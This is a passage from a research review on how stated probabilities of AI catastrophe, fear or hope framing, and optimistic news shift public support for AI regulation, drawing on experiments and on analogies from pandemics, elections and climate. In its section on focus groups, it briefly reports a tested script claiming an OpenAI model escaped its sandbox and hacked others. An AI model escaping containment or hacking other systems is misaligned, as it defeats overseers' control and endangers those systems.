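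Even if these were random samples of the public, the last ten-point rise would have a margin of error of about seven points. The Observatory doesn't think the 34% means much on its own, because some participants don't take the questions seriously. The nearly fivefold rise in under four years, measured with the same method, is harder to dismiss.

Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, when very few people would have thought of AI unprompted. At the Harvard talk, the attendees who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most, so repeating the 2023 surveys today would probably produce smaller shifts. A low figure could also have a different effect now, because more readers are already worried and it could reassure them.

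### Fear, hope and confidence in regulation

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. The "fear" article covered only the dangers. The "hope" article gave much of its space to promising efforts to reduce them, and the "mixed" article moved from one to the other.

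The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fear group called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third as large in the fear group as in the control group. Roniger found that readers thought the fear article less credible than the others, which partly offset the fear it caused. Perceived risk might have risen more if they had believed the article more.

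Policy support didn't follow the same order. Roniger reused Rethink Priorities' question about an FDA-style agency for AI. All three groups that had read an article supported the agency more than the control group did. The hope group had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers in the hope group were less alarmed than those in the fear group but appeared at least as willing to regulate.

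Her explanation is that readers of the hope article were more confident that regulation would work. Fear was also associated with support for regulation, but belief in its effectiveness seemed to matter more. This is what the extended parallel process model predicts, since in that model fear is useful only when people trust the proposed response. The model could also help explain why stating a low probability might not reduce support. A writer who says "experts put the chance at 1%, and these safety rules would reduce it further" makes the threat seem smaller but strengthens the case for the rules.

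The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Participants who felt more afraid tended to support the pause more, and those who felt more hopeful tended to support it less. Rethink Priorities found a similar split in its 2023 poll, where people's estimates of extinction risk were related to their support for a pause but only weakly to their support for an agency. Together, the two studies, which had different designs, suggest that a reassuringly low probability could reduce support for drastic measures more than support for ordinary regulation.

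The dissertation provides only limited evidence. With roughly 300 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in support between two articles would be about seven percentage points, so a five-point difference between the fear and hope articles could go undetected. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions or the confidence in regulation, and people who already liked regulation may simply have been more willing to say it would work. She also used only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the texts could explain the results. Roniger writes that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

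Roniger notes, as a side result, that Republicans in the sample saw a higher risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it, which is a reason for caution about inferring policy views from risk perceptions. Making the risk seem larger won't persuade people who object to the regulator.

### Which messages people find compelling

Campaigners have also tested warnings, usually to find out which ones to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues against starting with extinction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

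"Did best" here refers only to results from maximum difference scaling, a method in which people compare messages with one another. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

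The match-ups between messages were randomised, but every participant judged messages on many themes. The study had no group that read only about extinction and no control group that read no messages. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't measure participants' beliefs or policy views before and after. The scores therefore show only how the messages compare with each other. If the jobs messages would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction messages 10, extinction would come last despite being nearly as effective. It would also come last if the jobs messages got nobody to sign and the extinction messages made people less willing to sign. The ranking can't distinguish these cases, although the extinction messages demobilise people only in the second.

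Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The mental health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written extinction message might also have changed the score for existential risk. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a large-scale harm, scored higher than those about existential risk, which suggests that abstraction put people off more than the scale of the disaster did.

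Trippenbach and colleagues write as campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their stated aim is to mobilise parts of the public to demand policies that would reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and their strategy is to begin with everyday harms and build up to broader rules. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to favour other themes over it. But a ranking is not enough to support their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme". Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the top-ranked theme, jobs, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

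More recent focus groups suggest that a warning's source and evidence can matter a lot. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reactions from moment to moment as they listen to a script. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

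For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had recently escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

This research was qualitative, with no random assignment, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Still, a published p(doom) is closer to the first script than to the second, because readers have to trust somebody's judgement to accept it. People who distrust that person may ignore a figure of 1% as readily as one of 20%.

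In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies Engagious lists include government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these to the general idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked them too, but some doubted that they would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" If Roniger is right about confidence in regulation, such doubts might reduce support more than a low stated probability of catastrophe would.

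### Ceiling effects

Warnings can also fail to raise support because it is already near its maximum, which is known as a ceiling effect. At the Harvard talk, for example, Kestin and Soares asked attendees to choose a range for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it could have risen by at most seven points.

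The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The median jumped a whole range because a modest number of people crossed a boundary, while 61% of attendees didn't change their answer at all. The mean, which is less sensitive to this, rose by 6.4 points. As a share of the distance to the highest possible answer, that is about 14%. Agreement covered 43% of its remaining distance, and strong agreement, which rose from 73% to 85%, covered 44%. Measured this way, the audience's sense of priority moved further than its estimates did. (One reason for caution, besides the missing control group, is that Soares gave the talk himself.)

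Agreement would have had more room to rise in other groups. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same sentence about global priority, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 78% of voters favoured mandatory safety standards. A warning could raise that support by at most 22 points, but a low p(doom) could in principle lower it by as many as 78. The small effects of warnings on popular policies therefore don't show that a low p(doom) would have small effects too.

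Answers at the top of the scale may also be hard to shift because "strongly agree" covers a wide range of strength of feeling. Some people might feel only just strongly enough to choose it, while others would still choose it if their estimate of the risk halved. If most supporters are in the second group, a low figure could weaken their views considerably without any visible change in support. An experimenter can reduce this problem by also asking how much people would give up to get the measures they favour.

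### Belief and policy support compared

Across the studies, people's beliefs and policy views often shift in the same direction, but the sizes of the two shifts are barely related.

| Study | Comparison | Belief or concern | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five extinction headlines or none, randomised | Capability rating up 0.25–0.28 (1–5 scale) | Measured, but no result in the main article |
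| Roniger | Fear article or none, randomised | "Extremely high" risk: 9%, against 2% | Higher for FDA-style regulation and for a pause |
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | One negative sentence or none, randomised | – | Support for developing AI: 55%, against 58% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after a news item | Mean extinction estimate up 4–11 points | Government moratorium: 22% to 35% |
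| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk | Mean estimate up 6.4 points | Global priority: 93% to 96% |

In the Observatory's surveys, extinction estimates rose by about 7.6 points on average across the seven news items, and support for a government moratorium rose by 13 points, or about 1.7 points of support for each point of belief. At Harvard the ratio was about 0.5, for support of a statement that doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. The earlier calculations about a low p(doom) assumed a ratio of 0.6, which is between the two. But neither ratio isolates the effect of belief, because the news items also argued for a pause and the Harvard audience was already near the top of the scale.

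The ratios also come from people whose estimates went up. Support gained this way might not disappear when estimates come down, particularly if people have since found other reasons for it. Roniger's hope article comes closest to testing this. It left readers less alarmed than the fear article did, but their support for an agency was no lower. The hope article also gave readers other reasons to support an agency, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a low number.

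People's private behaviour is an even poorer guide to the policies they want. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment in which 482 people were told that unrestricted AI tools erode children's quantitative skills and 511 were not. The information shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations, so that people on average expected harm rather than benefit. Demand for the tools hardly changed, but support for collective restrictions rose. Parents may have felt that their own child would fall behind if they stopped while others kept using AI, which would be a good reason to want a rule for everyone. An experiment that measured demobilisation only by whether people kept using chatbots would have missed the rise in support for restrictions.

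Some of the missing evidence on policy may already exist in data that Hoes and Gilardi have deposited in a public archive. They asked participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in their second experiment they also asked about AI governance. If the 3,000 people in the first experiment were split evenly, each group had about 750, enough to distinguish a difference of five or six percentage points in petition signing from chance. Analyzing these data would show whether headlines about extinction can move people to act, but not whether a smaller number in the headline would stop them.

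## Experiments with optimistic messages about AI

Optimistic messages about AI are the closest researchers have come to testing how a low stated probability of catastrophe affects support for regulation. In the largest of three experiments, an optimistic statement reduced demand for government intervention by less than three percentage points. The two smaller experiments found no clear reduction, but both could easily have missed one of that size. Pessimistic messages tended to have a larger effect in the opposite direction.

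### Good and bad news about energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy, two read that it uses a lot of energy, and a control group read nothing. In each pair, one group's text cited scientists and the other's cited a news article. The source made little difference, so the main results combine the two groups in each pair.

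According to the positive text, AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and could cut their carbon emissions by up to 90% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. According to the negative text, adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The intervals below come from the standard errors that Brodeur and colleagues report.

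| Outcome | Control average | Positive text (95% interval) | Negative text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 (14.4 to 26.7) | −29.4 (−35.8 to −23.0) |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (−9.8 to 1.4) | +5.4 (−0.1 to 11.0) |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 (9.8 to 21.1) | −6.3 (−12.0 to −0.5) |

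Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the confidence interval for that effect includes zero. They had registered one-sided tests in advance, which make significance easier to reach, yet the fall still missed it (p = 0.069), while the rise from the negative text was significant (p = 0.027). The 9.7-point gap between the positive and negative groups is much more certain (p < 0.001). The experiment therefore shows that people who read good news want less regulation than people who read bad news, but it leaves open whether good news lowers support compared with no news.

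A true fall of 4.2 points would be small but not trivial. Answers to the regulation question had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the fall is about 0.08 standard deviations. That is equivalent to support for a measure falling from 65% to roughly 62%. Brodeur and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations. They would have needed about 2,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.08.

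The negative text seems to have affected support for regulation more than the positive text did, but it also changed beliefs more. For each point of change in belief about the environment, support for regulation changed by about a fifth of a point with either text (4.2/20.5 for the positive text and 5.4/29.4 for the negative). There is no sign here that people respond to bad news but ignore good news once they have accepted it.

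When asked what the positive text said about AI's environmental impact, readers gave it an average score above 70. Their own beliefs ended up at about 29, at most a third of the way from the control group's 8.5 to the score they gave the text. This shift is similar to the weight people usually give advice in experiments, and much larger than workers' shift towards the forecasts of job losses. Some of it could be anchoring, because readers scored the text and then their own beliefs on the same scale within minutes, while the control group had no text to score.

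The positive text was also a poor argument against regulation. It says that AI can save energy in buildings, but a reader could believe this and still want limits on how much electricity data centres use. It also says that the largest savings depend on government policy. A low p(doom) concerns the harm that safety rules are meant to prevent, so it could reduce support for those rules more than this text reduced support for environmental rules.

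Good news also had less effect on people's broader views of AI. The negative text was only about electricity, but it lowered expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive text raised them by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Articles about AI's benefits or its risks

A US experiment from May 2024 covered a much wider range of benefits. About 3,000 people read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about what AI could do for medicine, jobs, public safety and education, and others read an article of similar length about AI's dangers in the same areas. The experiment measured all outcomes on scales from 1 to 7.

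The benefits article raised beliefs about AI's impact on these areas and on quality of life by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 and fell by 0.67. (The published text gives exactly the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The experiment measured support for regulation by asking how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development. The risks article raised the average answer by 0.21 points. The benefits article did not significantly lower it, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The benefits article also did not change agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, while the risks article raised agreement by 0.31.

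Optimism makes people like AI more, and it may also reduce their support for regulation by too little for this experiment to detect reliably. The risks article raised support by about 0.26 points for each point of change in belief. If support responds to beliefs at the same rate in both directions, the benefits article, which had half the effect on beliefs, should lower it by about 0.1 points. With groups of this size, a fall would have to reach about 0.16 points to be statistically significant, so the experiment would usually miss one of 0.1.

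The wording of the question may also have hidden a fall in support for strict rules. Someone who has just read that AI will transform medicine and education may think regulating it is more important, because more depends on getting it right, but also want looser rules.

The comparison with the control group has another weakness. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This left 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned an article were excluded, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI.

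A single optimistic sentence had even less effect than an article. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for developing AI was 59% among people who read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 58% among those who did not.

### Optimistic politicians and real petitions

The clearest evidence that optimism can lower demand for government action comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's three-paragraph statement about automation and AI, while a control group of 3,304 read none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect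 workers. A third, balanced statement combined the two.

In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on these issues. The optimistic statement reduced this by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.0. The pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 points, and the balanced statement, which presented both good and bad possibilities, raised it by 4.0. The balanced statement's effect was closer to the pessimistic one's, which is some reason to doubt that an article with both a low and a high p(doom) would reassure people on average.

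The question about intervention covered measures to promote AI as well as to restrain it. The optimistic statement also raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. Some readers may have stopped supporting restrictions while others started wanting government help for AI companies. If so, the 2.6-point drop would understate the fall in support for restrictions.

The results for particular policies point the other way. When Battiston and colleagues also asked people to choose from nine policies, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, though the effects were only marginally significant. Perhaps reading anything about AI made people think someone should oversee those companies. Reading a low p(doom) might also raise support for such constraints.

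People responded more to the statement, optimistic or pessimistic, that went against their initial beliefs about the technology, as the averaging rule predicts. The worried people whom a low forecast of catastrophe would reassure are also the most likely to campaign for regulation.

Battiston and colleagues then offered participants a choice of three real petitions on the website Change.org: one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered willingness by about three points. The balanced statement therefore made people more likely to want intervention and less likely to say they would sign anything. Since one of the petitions was in favour of promoting AI, a fall in signing is not the same as a fall in support for restrictions. (Stated willingness is also a generous measure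 of action. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign.)

### Less effect than bad news

| Experiment | Measure | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter environmental regulation (−100 to 100) | −4.2, not significant | +5.4 |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Politicians should intervene | −2.6 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |

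In Battiston and colleagues' data, demand for intervention was about nine percentage points lower in the optimistic group than in the pessimistic group, but more than two thirds of that gap came from the pessimistic statement. Without a control group, the whole gap could be mistaken for the effect of optimism. The same mistake would be easy to make in an experiment that compared low and high probabilities of catastrophe but lacked a control group given no probability.

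One reason for the imbalance may be that many people don't believe good news about AI. When Engagious played its focus groups a "techno-optimistic" script, participants doubted its claims about longer lives, food production and the economy. They also didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or make a good tutor for children. But the script may have been bad, and modest claims might well have reassured them more.

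People can also find an argument against regulation convincing and still want regulation. In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 US adults about requiring AI programs that make important decisions, such as in hiring or health care, to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including that so much caution would hurt innovation. The researchers still concluded that the public was warier of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

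### Reassurance about safety itself

No published experiment appears to have told people that an AI model passed its safety tests, or that experts consider a catastrophe remote, and then measured their support for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* surveyed US adults in June 2026 on whether companies should have to publish the results of their safety tests, which doesn't show how people would react to a good result. In AI Impacts' poll, counterarguments to AI risk lowered people's estimates of doom, but the poll had no policy questions. The experiments on consensus messages about beneficial AI measured support for research rather than regulation.

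Experiments on environmental policy give some idea of how reassurance from AI companies might affect support for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary programmes by companies weaken demand for stricter laws among voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes weakened demand in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry took part.

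Malhotra (2019) uses plastic packaging to explain the design. The researchers first asked people whether they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. The scheme involved either half or all of the companies and required either 30% or 70% recycled content.

The number of companies taking voluntary action mattered more than how demanding that action was. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing voluntarily, 16% when all companies joined an undemanding scheme, and 4% when all joined a demanding one.

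For AI, the equivalent might be an announcement that every leading company tests its models before release. This could reduce support for a law even among people who still consider AI very dangerous, because they might think the law would add little. Readers could likewise take a low p(doom) as a sign that somebody already has the problem under control. Adding "if companies keep their current safeguards" to the figure would encourage that interpretation, while adding "if governments require safeguards" would discourage it.

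The effect may be weaker for AI, partly because few people can judge what it means for a model to pass a safety test, whereas they can picture a container made of 30% recycled plastic. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents in the seven countries they surveyed generally preferred government authority over AI to private authority. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation, so even people who trust the companies may not see their assurances as a substitute for a law. This evidence is only correlational, and nobody in the survey received such an assurance.

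### Benefits and probabilities are different kinds of reassurance

A message about AI's benefits increases what people expect to gain from the technology, while a low probability of catastrophe decreases what they expect to lose. In a simple version of the expected-cost account, someone supports a safety rule if

$$p \times r \times L > c + d \times B,$$

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of the risk that the rule removes, *L* is the size of the loss, *c* is the direct cost of the rule, *B* is the benefit of AI and *d* is the share of that benefit the rule would sacrifice. Good news raises *B*, and a low forecast lowers *p*.

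Suppose someone values the loss at 1,000 units and the benefit at 10, and puts *p* at 2%. A testing rule would halve the risk, cost 1 unit directly and sacrifice a tenth of the benefit. The expected gain from the rule is 10 and its total cost is 2, so they support it. If they come to expect twice the benefit from AI, the cost rises only to 3 and they still support the rule. If *p* instead drops to 0.2%, the expected gain drops to 1 and they oppose it.

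Either message, however, would turn this person against a ban that removes all the risk and sacrifices all the benefit. They support the ban at first because its expected gain is 20 and its loss is 11. Doubling the benefit raises the loss to 21, and the lower probability cuts the gain to 2. A weak response to good news is therefore little evidence of how a low probability would affect support for rules that sacrifice little, which are the kind most people favour.

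People who neglect probability could show the opposite pattern, responding to a vivid description of cured diseases and ignoring the difference between 2% and 0.2%. None of the three experiments can show which pattern is more common, because none involved extinction or varied the chance of a catastrophe. Electricity use and job losses are also familiar problems that people expect governments to manage, so news may affect views on regulating them differently from views on preventing an event that has never happened.

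All three experiments also measured attitudes in the same session as the reading. Brodeur and colleagues' survey took about five minutes, and they leave how long the effects last and what repetition does to future research. A single optimistic article may have no effect a month later. But people who follow AI news see forecasts repeatedly, so even a lasting effect from one reading could understate or overstate the effect of reading low probabilities of catastrophe for a year.

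## Experiments on pandemics, elections and climate that varied a stated forecast

Researchers have shown people different forecasts about pandemics, elections and climate change and compared what they were then willing to do or support, with mixed results. A more alarming estimate of how fast COVID-19 spread made people less willing to take precautions, while forecasts of mild and catastrophic global warming produced about the same support for climate policy.

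### A more infectious virus and fewer precautions

*Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports an online experiment that Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues ran early in the pandemic with 3,610 people in the US and the UK. One group saw an estimate of the virus's infectiousness from the bottom of the experts' range, another saw an estimate from the top, and a control group saw neither. A study of p(doom) would need a similar three-arm design, but it would vary the stated chance of a disaster rather than infectiousness.

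Participants thought the virus was far more infectious and dangerous than experts did, and seeing expert estimates only partly corrected them. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, which Akesson and colleagues call the fatalism effect.

Giving up on precautions can make sense if infection seems unavoidable. Akesson and colleagues explain the effect with a formal model, but a simpler calculation gives the idea. Suppose someone has *n* contacts with other people and each one carries a chance *s* of infection. Cancelling one contact raises the chance of escaping infection altogether by

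$$s \times (1-s)^{n-1}.$$

With 20 contacts, cancelling one lowers the risk of infection by 0.8 percentage points if *s* is 1% and by 1.9 points if *s* is 5%. If *s* is 30%, it lowers the risk by only 0.03 points, because at least one of the other 19 contacts will almost certainly pass on the virus anyway.

The effect of a lower figure therefore depends on the reader's initial estimate. Someone whose estimate of *s* falls from 30% to 5% has more reason to be careful, while someone whose estimate falls from 5% to 1% has less. Many participants were probably in the first position, because they had greatly overestimated the danger. Even the higher expert estimate was reassuring to them. This case contradicts the assumption that reassuring figures always make people less willing to act.

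Public opinion on AI doesn't look as fatalistic. The median US adult in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey put the chance of extinction by AI at 15%, low enough that people could still expect a law to help. Hearing a low forecast might encourage the minority who think catastrophe is nearly certain, but there's no obvious reason it would encourage everyone else.

Unlike a personal precaution, a law can also reduce everybody's risk at once. In the example with *s* at 30%, cancelling one contact barely improves the chance of escaping infection, but a rule that cut the risk of every contact from 30% to 1% would raise that chance from about 0.1% to 82%. People could therefore be fatalistic about their own precautions and still want the government to act. The experiment measured willingness to take personal precautions, so it can't show whether people who thought the virus unstoppable also opposed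 restrictions.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Election forecasters often report a candidate's probability of winning instead of the candidate's expected vote share. The two numbers can give very different impressions of the same polls. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how each affects voters.

In their first study, 4,151 Americans read a forecast for an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of their views. The researchers randomly varied the forecast and its format. Some people read that candidate's expected vote share, some the probability of winning, and some both. An expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. The table gives the average answers of people who saw only the vote share or only the probability.

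| What respondents read | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Across all the forecasts, people who saw a probability were also about 7 points more certain about who would win, on a scale from 0 to 100.

People who read "87%" expected something like a landslide but reported only a 70% chance of victory. If they had started at 50:50, they moved a little over half of the way to the stated probability. That is far more than the 2% to 11% of the way that workers moved towards forecasts of job losses from AI, probably because respondents knew nothing else about an imaginary race. (The starting point is a guess, since nobody asked for their priors.)

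Some respondents also confused the probability of winning with vote share. Among those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of it, as if an 87% chance of winning meant 87% of the votes. People could easily make a similar mistake about AI, remembering a 10% chance of AI killing most people as a claim that AI could kill 10% of people. Some surveys make this mistake more likely by defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity.

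### Paying to vote

The second study by Westwood and colleagues used a game with 1,171 participants to test whether forecasts affect behaviour. Each participant started with $15 and played five rounds, and was randomly assigned to one of two teams in each round. Voting for their team cost $1 and improved its chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw an expected vote share and a win probability, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

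People voted less as the win probability moved away from 50%. Moving it 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and moving it 40 points lowered voting by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the forecast favoured the player's team or the other one. If p(doom) worked the same way, figures of 5% and 95% would both discourage people from acting, since people could take either to mean that the outcome is already settled.

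Forecast vote shares had no detectable effect on voting. However, the estimated fall in voting for each point away from 50% was fairly similar for the two kinds of forecast, at 0.17 points for probabilities and 0.13 for vote shares. The estimate for vote shares was much less precise because they were all within 10 points of 50%. Probabilities may therefore discourage voters mainly because they express the same lead as a number further from 50%, such as 37 points away instead of 5.

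Players seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, not a precise calculation of whether it was worth the money. Voting cost $1 and winning paid $4 more than losing, so a vote was worth buying only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the result. The chance is that high only when the odds are very close to even, but people also voted when the odds were far from even. In a follow-up with 238 participants, telling players that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no difference.

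### From the game to real elections

It's uncertain how much of this applies to real turnout. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) reviews the dispute that followed the study. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the experiment were underconfident rather than overconfident, presumably because those who read a forecast of 87% said the chance was 70%. He also pointed out that voters normally see forecasts with headlines attached. Gelman thinks Silver was too harsh, since the experiment found that people expected much bigger winning margins after reading a probability.

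The psychologist Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities distort people's expectations but doubted that they keep voters at home. Four of their studies, with 854 participants, found no significant effect on intention to vote (p = 0.13). Urminsky added that the two formats give similar impressions in a close race, where a few missing voters could change the result, and differ most when one side is so far ahead that a great many people would have to stay at home to change it.

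Westwood's team replied that saying one will vote takes no effort. In their own first study, about 93% of respondents said they would vote whichever forecast they had read, which left little room to detect an effect. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's estimate was too noisy to support a conclusion, and said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Some evidence from real elections suggests that knowing the likely result lowers turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls come close to revealing the result, unlike forecasts made weeks earlier. The game also left out most of what motivates people to vote, such as a sense of duty and visits from campaigners.

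The cheap-talk argument also applies to AI, because people can support regulation in a survey without giving up time or money. In some polls, nearly four in five already do. A low stated p(doom) could leave those answers unchanged and still make people less willing to sign a petition or donate.

### Forecasts of mild and severe warming

The climate experiment most similar to the missing AI experiment took place in Spain. In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) randomly assigned 3,019 people to see one of six forecasts of global warming by 2100. Each person saw a graph and read that, according to some experts, the planet could warm by the forecast amount. The forecasts ranged from 1.5°C of warming with 15% more extreme weather events to 4°C with 200% more.

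Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, whether the state should pay for measures such as renewable power plants and subsidies for electric cars, and whether they would accept higher taxes to fund them. Answers to both questions did not differ significantly between the six forecasts, though willingness to pay taxes was slightly higher after the mildest and the worst forecasts than after those in between. People on the left supported the policies more than people on the right, and neither group responded to the forecasts.

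A ceiling effect may explain the result for renewable power, since support was already high, but it can't explain the result for taxes, where the typical answer was near the middle of the scale. Rodon and colleagues suggest that their forecasts may have been too abstract, and 2100 too far away, to feel urgent. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe also run to 2100.

The study could still have missed a modest effect. For each policy, about 330 respondents saw each forecast. If their answers had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two forecasts would have a margin of error of nearly half a point out of 10. The article also doesn't report how much warming people expected after seeing the graph, so it's unclear whether they believed the forecast.

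The Spanish forecasts varied how bad warming would be, not how likely it was. People who saw the 1.5°C forecast still read about a problem that was expected to get worse. Someone who reads that the chance of AI catastrophe is 1% learns that it probably won't happen, which seems more likely to reduce support than the 1.5°C forecast.

*Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 10,813 participants in India, the UK and the US. The messages said that climate change had made heat waves or floods in 2023 either "200% more likely" or "3 times more likely", which mean the same thing. All the messages raised the share of people who believed that climate change had made extreme weather more likely, by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and the format made no difference. An earlier US study by some of the same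 researchers had found percentages slightly more effective. So format doesn't always affect how people respond to a number they read, even though it greatly affected the probabilities people gave for extinction.

The messages also increased worry about climate change but had limited effects on policy support.

### Doom messages and good news

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of a frightening climate message. It compared 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one most like a doom message, which was meant to provoke negative emotions about climate change, raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, more than any of the others.

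The frightening climate forecast did not lower support for climate policies on average, but it appeared to do so among people who started out with low or moderate belief in climate change. This second result is less certain than the averages because Vlasceanu and colleagues hadn't asked everyone about their beliefs beforehand and had to estimate them with a statistical model. It suggests that a frightening forecast can reduce policy support among people who doubt the danger, and a p(doom) of 50% might have the same effect on readers who consider AI catastrophe science fiction.

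Participants could also earn real trees for an environmental charity by doing a tedious task with numbers. The negative message appeared to reduce the number of trees they earned. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of patience rather than become fatalistic. Sharing a post takes seconds, so the same message could easily increase sharing and reduce tree planting.

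A US experiment with 1,760 people tested a more explicitly fatalistic message. Some participants read that climate change "may soon outpace our ability to adapt" before reading a description of the climate measures in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Independents who saw this warning supported the law less. That fits the theory that fear backfires when people doubt the remedy, but an effect in only one of three political groups could also be chance.

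Good news about the climate is a closer parallel to a low p(doom), and again the evidence is mixed. Earlier research found that such news reduced people's motivation. *Good news about good news* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,001 Americans, some of whom read factual reports of progress in cutting emissions. On average, the reports did not change their worry about climate change, support for green industrial policy, or willingness to pay more tax or donate to a climate charity. If half the sample read the reports, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about four percentage points, so the study makes a large fall in concern or support unlikely but can't rule out a fall of two or three points.

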